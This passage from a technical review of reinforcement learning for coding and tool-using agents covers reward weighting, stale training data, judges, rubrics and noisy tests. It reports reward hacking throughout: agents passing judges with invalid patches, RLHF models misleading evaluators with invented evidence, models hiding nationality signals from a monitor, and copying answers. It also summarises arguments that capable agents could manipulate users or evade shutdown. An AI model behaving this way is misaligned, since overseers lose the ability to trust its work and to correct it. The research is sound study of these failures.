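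The advantage was smaller in larger models. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. MaxRL matched or slightly beat GRPO at pass@1 and did better at pass@k for high k, where GRPO often fell below the untrained model, a sign of lost diversity. The 4-billion-parameter model was also given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 27 at least once after MaxRL training, compared with 23 after GRPO training and 23 with no training.

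None of these experiments involved an agent making tool calls over many turns, and all of them were on-policy. Tajwar and colleagues leave multi-turn tool use and off-policy training to future work. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on questions it sets itself, reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the average and dividing by the standard deviation in early, uncontrolled runs. The mathematics of the weights is sound, but how much they help agents is still unknown. A weight of 1/p can also amplify test errors. If a faulty test passes one bad patch and the other seven fail, the bad patch receives an advantage of +7.

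### Trajectories from outdated policies

Agents' attempts vary widely in length. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows a coding agent up to 100 turns and 90 minutes for one attempt. If every update has to wait for the slowest attempt in the batch, much of the hardware sits idle. Many developers therefore train asynchronously, with some processors generating attempts while others update the weights and send them to the generators. An attempt can begin under one version of the policy and finish under another, and the policy may have changed several more times before the attempt is used in an update. Attempts generated by these older versions are called stale. The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's attempts, so stale ones bias the estimate.

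In principle, the ratio of new to old probability corrects the bias by giving more weight to trajectories that the current policy would produce more often. But the ratio for a whole trajectory is a product over its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the product would be about 21,000, and one trajectory could dominate the batch. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists several ways to limit the weights. GSPO, for example, adjusts the trajectory's ratio for its length before clipping it. CISPO caps each token's ratio but keeps every token in the update. Liu and colleagues chose CISPO because PPO's clipping discards the tokens where the policy is changing most on long trajectories. They modified it to drop any token whose ratio exceeds 2. Only about one token in 100,000 had a ratio that high, but some ratios exceeded 500.

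Mismatch can also arise without delay, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. *Stale but Stable* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, low-precision arithmetic and the routing of tokens between parts of the network. *COPC* (2026) points out that in methods that estimate the advantage at each step, the advantage is out of date as well as the ratio, because the rewards that followed an action came from the old policy's continuation.

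How much delay a run can tolerate depends on its settings. In experiments with Llama models, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that runs collapsed when the product of delay and learning rate exceeded a roughly constant value, so doubling the delay would require halving the learning rate. In *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026), Zhao, Xie and colleagues set a looser limit for tokens where the model was less certain. Their runs, which included long agent tasks, stayed stable with data up to 30 versions old. These runs matched GRPO without delay and trained 2.6 times as fast.

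### An overfitting test

Liu and colleagues tested whether training recipes keep working over long runs by repeatedly training Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the same 160 repair tasks. The model had already solved each task at least once in four attempts, so a sound recipe should get it to solve nearly all of them.

Two public recipes both climbed to about 70% and then became unstable. The recipe from SkyRL, which waits for all attempts to finish before each update, dropped to 36.2% at update 29 as the agent stopped submitting its work in many attempts, though it recovered within two updates. The asynchronous recipe from Prime-RL collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. Liu and colleagues then added corrections one at a time:

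| Recipe | Success on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Prime-RL's asynchronous recipe | About 70%, then collapse by pass 11 |
| With zero reward for invalid or unsubmitted attempts | 74.5%, then collapse from pass 42 |
| With a further check on the raw text of tool calls | Around 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| With corrections to the generating and training software | 93.0% over passes 100–150, 95.8% over passes 200–230 |

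The reward needs correcting because the policy gradient gives every token in a successful attempt the same positive advantage. When an agent writes a malformed tool call, the surrounding software often repairs it or returns a hint, and the attempt may still succeed. Training then reinforces the malformed call along with the rest of the attempt. Over many updates, the agent writes more malformed calls, until the software can no longer handle them.

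The software corrections reduced both delay and mismatch. One processor had been handling 186 requests at once while the others handled 8 each, and groups that waited for its attempts went out of date. In a later run on the full dataset, spreading the work evenly cut the average delay from 3.1 updates to 2.0 and the number of attempts discarded as too old from 27 per update to 0.8. Matching the arithmetic of the two programs cut a measure of their disagreement by more than half. Stale data was only part of the problem, since SkyRL's recipe had dipped without any delay and the recipes without the raw-text check still collapsed after the corrections.

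Liu and colleagues argue that the same weakness limits ordinary runs, although few developers train for hundreds of passes on 160 tasks. In their simple model, an agent learns unsolved tasks at rate g and loses solved ones at rate d, and its success rate settles at g/(g + d). If each update taught it 10% of the unsolved tasks and made it lose 1% of the solved ones, its success rate would level off at 91% even though every task was within its ability.

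Training with the corrected recipe on 3,606 tasks raised the model's score from 47.4% to 62.0% on a 483-task version of SWE-bench Verified. In related runs, changing a single setting could erase such gains. Adding GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowered the average score over ten checkpoints from 51.9% to 50.2%. That difference is within the spread between runs of the same recipe, but the score had fallen to 42.3% by update 350. With a penalty on long attempts, the score was better at first, reaching 60.0% at update 250, but fell to 20.3% by update 350.

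The training reward may not show such a decline. In a run on 7,500 tasks, Liu and colleagues removed a task from training once all eight attempts at it succeeded, and counted it as solved in the adjusted training reward from then on. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified at update 250 and lost 8.6 points over the next 200 updates, while the adjusted reward barely changed. When they retested the tasks removed by update 350, the model's success rate on them had fallen from about 95% at update 350 to 85% at update 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with the same settings stayed at about 97%, so removing solved tasks cannot by itself explain the forgetting. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to retain what it had learned while training on the harder tasks that remained.

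## Rewards for plausibility: reference likelihood and judges

A success check requires a result that a program can test, and much of the work people want from agents has none. For example, a test suite can't determine whether a report is well argued or a website looks right. Developers can instead reward plausibility, using either the likelihood of a reference answer or a judge's approval. The policy gradient works with both because it only requires a number for each attempt.

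### Scoring a known answer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare rewards that are all computed from the probability the model gives each token of the reference answer, a*, after reading a question x and writing some reasoning z. One pass through the network yields all of these probabilities, q₁ to q_L, where L is the number of tokens in a*. The last column of the table shows each reward for a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01.

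| Reward | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L | 0.008 |
| Average probability (RLPR) | (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_L) / L | 0.60 |
| Log-probability | log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_L | −4.8 |
| Average log-probability | (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_L) / L | −1.6 |

The unlikely third token makes the product very small but lowers the average probability by only a third. In a 100-token answer, one token can change that average by at most 0.01, so reasoning that leads to the decisive token gets only slightly more reward than reasoning that doesn't.

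The probability reward is a success rate in disguise:

π(a* | x, z) = E[ 1 if a = a*, otherwise 0 ]

where E averages over the answers a that the model might write after z. Suppose the reference answer is 42 and, after some reasoning, the model would write 42 three times in ten. A program that checks for an exact match would pay 1 three times in ten, and VeriFree pays 0.3 every time. The average is the same, so training pursues the same goal with less noise.

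That goal suits short answers with one correct form. If the model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Better reasoning that raised every token to 0.91 would multiply this by 28, but the reward would still be practically zero, and so would the leave-one-out advantages. The log-probability, however, would rise from −31.6 to −28.3, which is enough to learn from.

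Log-probability rewards also bring back some supervised fine-tuning. The reward itself depends on the model's weights, which gives its gradient a second term:

∇E[ log π(a* | x, z) ] = E[ log π(a* | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, z) ]

The first term is the policy gradient applied to the reasoning. The second is SFT on the reference answer, with the reasoning as part of the prompt.

JEPO, another method from 2025, scores a group of G pieces of reasoning together:

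group reward = log[ (1/G) Σᵢ π(a* | x, zᵢ) ]

Suppose four pieces of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The average of the logs is −3.5, but the log of the average is −1.6, because one good piece of reasoning is enough to raise the average probability. JEPO computes each piece's advantage as the group's reward (the log of the average) minus the reward the other three would have earned. The good piece gets +3.0 and the others get −0.3 each. As the group size G grows, the group's reward approaches the log of the model's overall chance of writing the reference answer. For a question with a single right answer, that is the same log p that MaxRL targets.

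### Short answers and long ones

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with each of these rewards. For short answers, they used two sets of mathematics problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The table gives results on MATH with groups of 32, averaged over two runs for the reinforcement-learning methods. For "greedy" answers, the model picks the most probable token at every step. For "sampled" answers, it draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.

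| | Llama greedy | Llama sampled | Llama perplexity | Qwen greedy | Qwen sampled | Qwen perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.9 |
| SFT on answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 18.3% | 12.0% | 2.0 |
| Reward of 1 for a correct answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.3 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.9 |
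| Average probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 57.4% | 47.3% | 2.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.6 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gives every token in them a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that it gives their tokens a probability of about one half on average.

The choice of reward hardly mattered with greedy answers, but with sampled answers Qwen scored 11 points lower under the log-probability reward than under the ordinary success reward. Perplexity suggests that log-probability training teaches the model to keep some probability on every answer that might be right, so a random draw lands on a wrong one more often. The reward encourages this because lowering the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes the success rate but reduces the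 log-probability by 4.6. On DeepScaleR, the gap in sampled success was of similar size for both models. This could matter for agents, which usually sample their outputs, but the experiments covered only single answers, with no tools or later turns.

The two remaining datasets, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), have long answers that no program can check. Each has about 50,000 training examples. The probability reward failed on these datasets, as expected from the arithmetic. Llama's perplexity on proofs was 3.62 both before and after training with that reward. Training with the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, the same as SFT without reasoning.

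The match arose because the models had almost stopped reasoning. Llama's reasoning on proofs shrank from an average of 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5, including formatting tokens. Even before training, the models gave reference answers a higher log-probability after shorter reasoning, so the reward favoured short reasoning from the start. On the short-answer problems, the reasoning also shrank at first but grew back later in training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse on long answers by penalising short reasoning and by strengthening the pull towards the starting model. Both methods preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. In its developers' own experiments, JEPO eventually beat SFT on long answers with roughly ten times as much training and larger batches, so short runs may explain part of the failure.

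Reference likelihood thus works best on short, checkable answers, where developers need it least. Agent tasks usually produce long outputs, and a correct patch may share few tokens with the reference patch. Some credit-assignment methods use the same likelihoods more narrowly, to weight an agent's individual steps.

### Reward models, model judges and rubrics

A judge needs no reference answer. The oldest version for language models is the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites built by language models, uses the standard recipe. The reward model gives each output a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted choice:

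probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 88%. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if people tend to choose the more confident of two wrong answers, confident answers get higher scores.

Developers can also skip this training and ask a general language model to judge responses. Its verdicts can depend on the order of the options, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* runs every comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. A judge can also give many responses the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight responses, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are ties, which provide no training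 signal for preferring one response to the other.

A model judge agrees with people more often on some criteria than on others. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains a tool-using agent partly on the verdicts of Qwen3-235B, an open model. On 100 trajectories, the judge agreed with human labels on quality in 89% of cases, on faithfulness in 83% and on usefulness in 81%. These were reference trajectories, so the figures don't measure how well the judge will assess an agent that training has pushed towards outputs the judge gets wrong.

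A judge that disagrees with a success check is not always wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) includes several verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on customer-service conversations from τ-bench. In one conversation, the agent made all three database changes the customer wanted, and the benchmark's reward depends only on those changes. The judge rejected the conversation because the agent had repeatedly written to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the company's policy forbade.

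A rubric makes a judge's standards explicit by listing criteria, which the judge marks one at a time. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. For coding agents, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) generates a rubric for each bug, with criteria on which files matter, what kind of edit to make, whether the agent works in a sensible order and how many steps it takes. An invented rubric for the DeepChem bug might ask whether the agent:

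- reproduced the error
- edited `set_shard`
- recorded the new shape of X
- recorded the new shape of y
- finished within 40 turns

The failed attempt from the first section meets all of these except the fourth. With equal weights, it earns 0.8, but the hidden test gives it 0.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) work out when partial credit is worth giving. If a judge's errors on K criteria are independent, averaging the K verdicts cuts the variance of the reward to at most 1/(4K), but it also biases the reward, because incomplete work now earns some credit. They measured both effects on instructions that a program can check, such as "use exactly three bullet points". When asked for a single verdict, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 55% of the fully correct responses. When asked about one requirement at a time, it recognised 86% of the requirements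 that a response had met. It caught about 71% of failures either way.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric rewards from this judge. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%, compared with 88.9% when the exact program supplied the reward. In shorter runs, replacing the machine-written rubric with the true list of requirements raised the score by 2.6 points, and replacing the judge with the program added only another 0.6. Using a much weaker judge lowered the score far more. When the starting model judged responses by the machine-written rubrics, the score stayed at 73.8%, compared with 84.0% when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. When the judge shared the policy's weights as they changed, the score fell to 55.1% within 400 steps, because the shared model learned to approve every response instead of writing better ones.

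These were single responses, but rubrics have helped agents too. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric-based reward model to choose which of a coding agent's attempts to train on. The resulting agent passed more tests than one trained on attempts chosen by test results alone. Test results don't distinguish a clean repair from one that succeeded after twenty wasted turns, and supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate both. The rubric supplements the success check, and the developers fine-tune on the chosen attempts, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the rubric than in a long reinforcement-learning run.

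### Approval that rises without correctness

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the reward averages out over many attempts, and subtracting a baseline removes any bias that adds the same amount to every attempt at a task. A bias does harm when it favours some attempts over others, such as those with a confident closing statement. Training makes those attempts more common, so the average bias grows.

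Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), showed this happening to human judges. In two set-ups, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One used a reward model trained on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, and the other used a reward model trained on people's assessments of arguments about such passages. In the third, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per question and ten per program.

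| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of them. With the specialised reward model, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. In programming, the same rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The coding model wrote less readable programs that passed evaluators' simple tests but failed on harder inputs.

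The models are old and small, and the evaluators had little time. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a judge. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because they had seen evaluators rely on about that many simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts did with each other (0.59 against 0.63). The result therefore applies to weak tests as much as to weak judges.

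Newer judges show the same pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on the verdicts of ordinary model judges kept scoring higher with the training judge while their scores from a stronger judge began to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar split for rubrics and proposes scoring all attempts at a task on the same random subset of criteria, so that the target keeps changing. Other developers rewrite the rubric during training, but *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that these revisions respond only to tricks the policy has already used. When the policy is an agent, the judge can also inspect the environment directly, which isn't possible with plain text. In ProRe, a system described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the judge sends its own requests to the live environment instead of relying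 on the agent's record. The survey still lists robustness under long training as an open problem.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure in a multi-turn agent. To train coding agents without running each project's software, the researchers trained one language model to predict what commands would print and another to predict the test results. The second model reads the agent's patch, the tests and the developers' own fix, then writes a test report and a verdict. It is a judge because it runs nothing, although it learned from real test results.

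Two training runs differed in whether this judge reasoned before its verdict. With reasoning, the agent's reward rose steadily. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, measured with real tests, rose from 52.0% after SFT to 55.0%, though runs of a single agent can differ by that much. Without reasoning, the attempts suddenly became much shorter after step 20, because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the judge passed.

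In a comparison on 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. The full 32-billion-parameter judge reached 75.4%, and 22% of the patches it passed were wrong. So a judge that makes many errors can support training for a while, at least if the errors are hard to trigger on purpose. A short invalid patch is easy to produce, and an agent that tries thousands of patches will soon find one that the judge accepts. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of old attempts does little to reveal this problem.

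### Rewards grounded in consequences

Such failures are one reason to prefer measured results, and Silver and Sutton (2025) give another in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They call a reward human prejudgement if an expert approves an action before seeing what it leads to, and grounded if the reward arises from the action's effects on the world. People can supply grounded rewards too. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, but someone who eats the cake and reports that it was good is measuring a consequence.

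The main argument against human prejudgement in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is that rating actions before seeing their results limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't learn a better strategy if the rater fails to appreciate it. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. If it had been trained to win the approval of the experts of the day, it might not have kept those strategies.

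The argument holds for ideas that look bad until they work. It is weaker for ideas that a judge could never have had but would recognise as good, since the judge's approval can reinforce those. The evidence comes mostly from games and formal proofs, where the rules define success completely, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not succeed on open-ended problems. A narrow test also limits what gets rewarded. Once an agent fixes X and y, the DeepChem test gives no reward for fixing the other two arrays. An agent may also learn to exploit the test itself.

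For open-ended goals, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that a user can steer. A neural network would combine measured signals that suit the goal, such as heart rate, sleep and step count for "improve my fitness", and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. They expect this to correct many misaligned rewards by trial and error, but say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

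Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail with sufficiently capable agents. He first criticizes the reward signals. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure or manipulate the user. A better method for choosing among the signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

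He also doubts that developers could keep correcting the reward. Today they watch an agent, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward. An agent that plans well enough would foresee this and hide its intentions or make itself hard to switch off. Even a perfect reward function might not prevent that, because the agent chooses plans by its own learned estimate of their value, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted.

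The examples make a good case that any single measurement can be abused, but they don't prove that every combination can. Byrnes supports that broader claim mainly by inviting others to write down a reward function he can't break. His prediction about correction concerns agents far more capable than those he was writing about in April 2025, so experiments on current agents can't settle it. He exempts language models of that time from the worst of the problem because, he argues, most of their behaviour came from imitating human text. In a later post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that future reward functions will be written in code, which captures intentions less well than ordinary language. A reward function could include a language model that reads ordinary language, but Byrnes argues that agents would still game a learned component, only in a different way. The *SWE-World* run is a small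 example of this.

### Approving steps by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the same worry as Byrnes and reach almost the opposite conclusion to Silver and Sutton. They want an agent to learn only those long plans that its overseer can follow. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's forecast:

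ordinary: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. This is prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense, and Farquhar and colleagues choose it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a reward that the agent collects with a later action. If later rewards are never credited to the early action, training gives the agent no incentive to set them up. They prove this for an idealised agent, which at each step has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

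In the first MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. A language model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code would pass. Its code earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA, using the same reward for each step, earned less reward but did better on the good tests. This held over ten runs of each method.

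In a second experiment, on loan applications, the model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and then to decide by the tone. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without access to the nationality.

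Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the model finish each attempt and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The hidden signalling returned, because the first step could now earn approval by influencing the frozen copy. This result conflicts directly with the advice to reward consequences, and it is also evidence against several automatic methods of scoring an agent's steps.

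These experiments are weak evidence about agents, though. Each attempt had two steps, the researchers had built the hack into the environment, and in the coding task they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiments don't show how MONA would affect a 30-turn repair, where an overseer would have to forecast the value of every search and edit. The method also leaves each step exposed to all the weaknesses of judges. A model could still write code that just returns the expected outputs, or win approval for a step with a persuasive explanation, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

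Byrnes finds MONA too limiting because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will probably need long-term goals of their own. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a drawback too. They doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder.

The horizon can also be longer than one step. In a third experiment, a simple agent moving boxes around a grid was meant to push one box into a hole, but it could get more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. When approval was accurate, the agent could do the task properly by looking one step ahead. When approval was noisier, it had to look further ahead to do the task at all, and with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues could still find a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the hack,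 but they knew beforehand which hack they were trying to exclude.

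## When the success check is wrong

An outcome reward reproduces the mistakes of its success check, which can pass a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative). These mistakes may only slow training, or they may teach the agent something other than the task, depending largely on whether the agent can influence when they happen.

### What common checks miss

Most coding agents train against hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which each task comes from a bug report and the developers' fix. Some tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that a patch hasn't broken the rest of the program. The agent's patch must pass all of them. The tests miss any behaviour that nobody wrote a test for,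 such as the other two arrays in the DeepChem bug. They can also reject a good patch that differs from the developers' own.

For agents that work in business software, the check usually examines the final state of a database. τ-bench compares it with the state that the right actions would have produced. That comparison cannot detect breaches of company policy that leave no trace in the data, and it can penalise harmless differences, such as an extra note on a customer's record. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for building practice environments, uses a list of conditions instead. If the task is to pay invoices over 10,000 only when a manager has approved them, one condition requires that the approved invoices be paid and another requires that the rest stay unpaid. This check misses any change that no condition covers.

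An exact-match check compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. It suits names and numbers, but it may reject "one half" when the stored answer is "0.5". It also accepts a right answer however the agent reached it, even by a lucky guess.

### Correct work that fails the tests

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

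- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the implementation that the task did not specify.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the task description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The tests for one task on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name did not appear in the task description, so a working fix that used another name failed. A SymPy task described one fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

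The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed. But the flawed tasks it found, about 82, still make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Human reviewers had screened the benchmark for such faults in 2024. Training sets of thousands of tasks probably contain more, since few developers have the resources to review them as closely.

A test that requires an unstated name mostly wastes training effort, because the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The result is worse if the model has already seen the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a parameter from a later version of Django, a web framework. The tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't. Training on this task would reward the model for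 remembering the project's history.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a second audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Human reviewers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while a review led by AI agents found 4.1%.

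### Random errors

Suppose the check passes each failed attempt with probability f and rejects each successful one with probability n, whatever the attempt contains. With a true pass rate of p,

expected reward = (1 − n)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − n − f)p

Only p depends on the model's weights, so the gradient of the expected reward is (1 − n − f)∇p. As long as f and n add up to less than 1, it points in the same direction as the gradient for a perfect check, but is smaller.

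This holds even when most rewards go to failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and the check has f = 0.05 and n = 0.2. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 succeed, of which 400 are rewarded, and 9,500 fail, of which 475 are rewarded. Failures make up 54% of the rewarded attempts, but the gradient keeps its direction and 75% of its size because the check rewards 80% of successes and only 5% of failures. After subtracting the average reward of 0.0875, the average advantage is +0.71 for successes and −0.04 for failures.

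With the same error rates, the share of undeserved rewards falls quickly as the agent improves:

| True pass rate | Expected reward | Share of rewarded attempts that are failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.088 | 54% |
| 20% | 0.200 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.425 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.725 | 0.7% |

Random errors still hurt training. On a task the agent can't solve at all, a false-positive rate of 5% gives 34% of groups of eight attempts at least one pass. The updates from these groups average out to zero but add noise. False positives also weaken MaxRL's emphasis on hard tasks. With large groups, these error rates cut its weight on a task with a 1% pass rate from 100 to 13. If error rates differ between tasks, training gives less weight to the tasks with worse checks.

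The argument also holds only if the agent learns from its own attempts. If an expert had the same 5% pass rate and developers used this check to select its trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, more than half of the selected examples would be failures, and the agent would learn to imitate them.

### Training with a deliberately faulty check

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the effect of random errors by corrupting a test suite's verdicts at fixed rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates (two passes through the data) per run. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems with uncorrupted tests, where the model scored about 12.8% before training.

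| False-positive rate f | False-negative rate n | 1 − n − f | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results fell in the order the formula predicts: the model improved when 1 − n − f was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. The collapse was far steeper than a value of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues think the model may have started writing longer answers, which would have added false negatives because answers over the length limit earned nothing.

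The two settings at 0.3 differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward. For a task with a 13% pass rate, a check that misses 70% of successes roughly halves the expected update, while one that passes 70% of failures cuts it to less than a quarter, because its rewards vary much more. False positives therefore shrink the update more than false negatives do while an agent is still weak.

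In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, a noisy check affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, as long as 1 − n − f is above zero. Their training runs were too short to confirm this. Each problem also called for a single answer, with no tools or later turns. More importantly, the errors were random, so the language model could not learn which wrong programs would pass.

### Errors that an agent can find

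Real false positives tend to have causes. A test suite that never tries an empty file will pass every program that crashes on one. The false-positive rate f is then an average over the agent's failed attempts, and training can raise it by changing what those attempts contain. If n stays fixed, the gradient gains a second term:

gradient of expected reward = (1 − n − f)∇p + (1 − p)∇f

The first term improves the agent at the task, while the second makes its failures more likely to pass the check. The second term is multiplied by 1 − p, which is largest on tasks the agent usually fails. With the numbers above, this factor is 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the first term.

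Suppose one failed attempt in twenty uses a shortcut that always passes, and no other failed attempt passes. At the start, f is still 5% and the average reward is still 0.0875, so this check has the same error rates as the random one. But a shortcut has an advantage of +0.91, a correct solution averages +0.71, and every other failure gets −0.09. An agent does best under the random check by solving every task, which earns 0.8 on average, but under this check it can earn 1 every time by always taking the shortcut, with a true pass rate of zero.

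Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. A better test does not always prevent it. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's saved history. The flaw was that agents could read the solution, and no test of the code could have caught the copying because the patches were correct.

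An agent that has learned to exploit flawed checks can also exploit kinds of flaws it wasn't trained on. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. The ability to exploit a check is evidently distinct from the tendency to do so, and training can change one more than the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more common.

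### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

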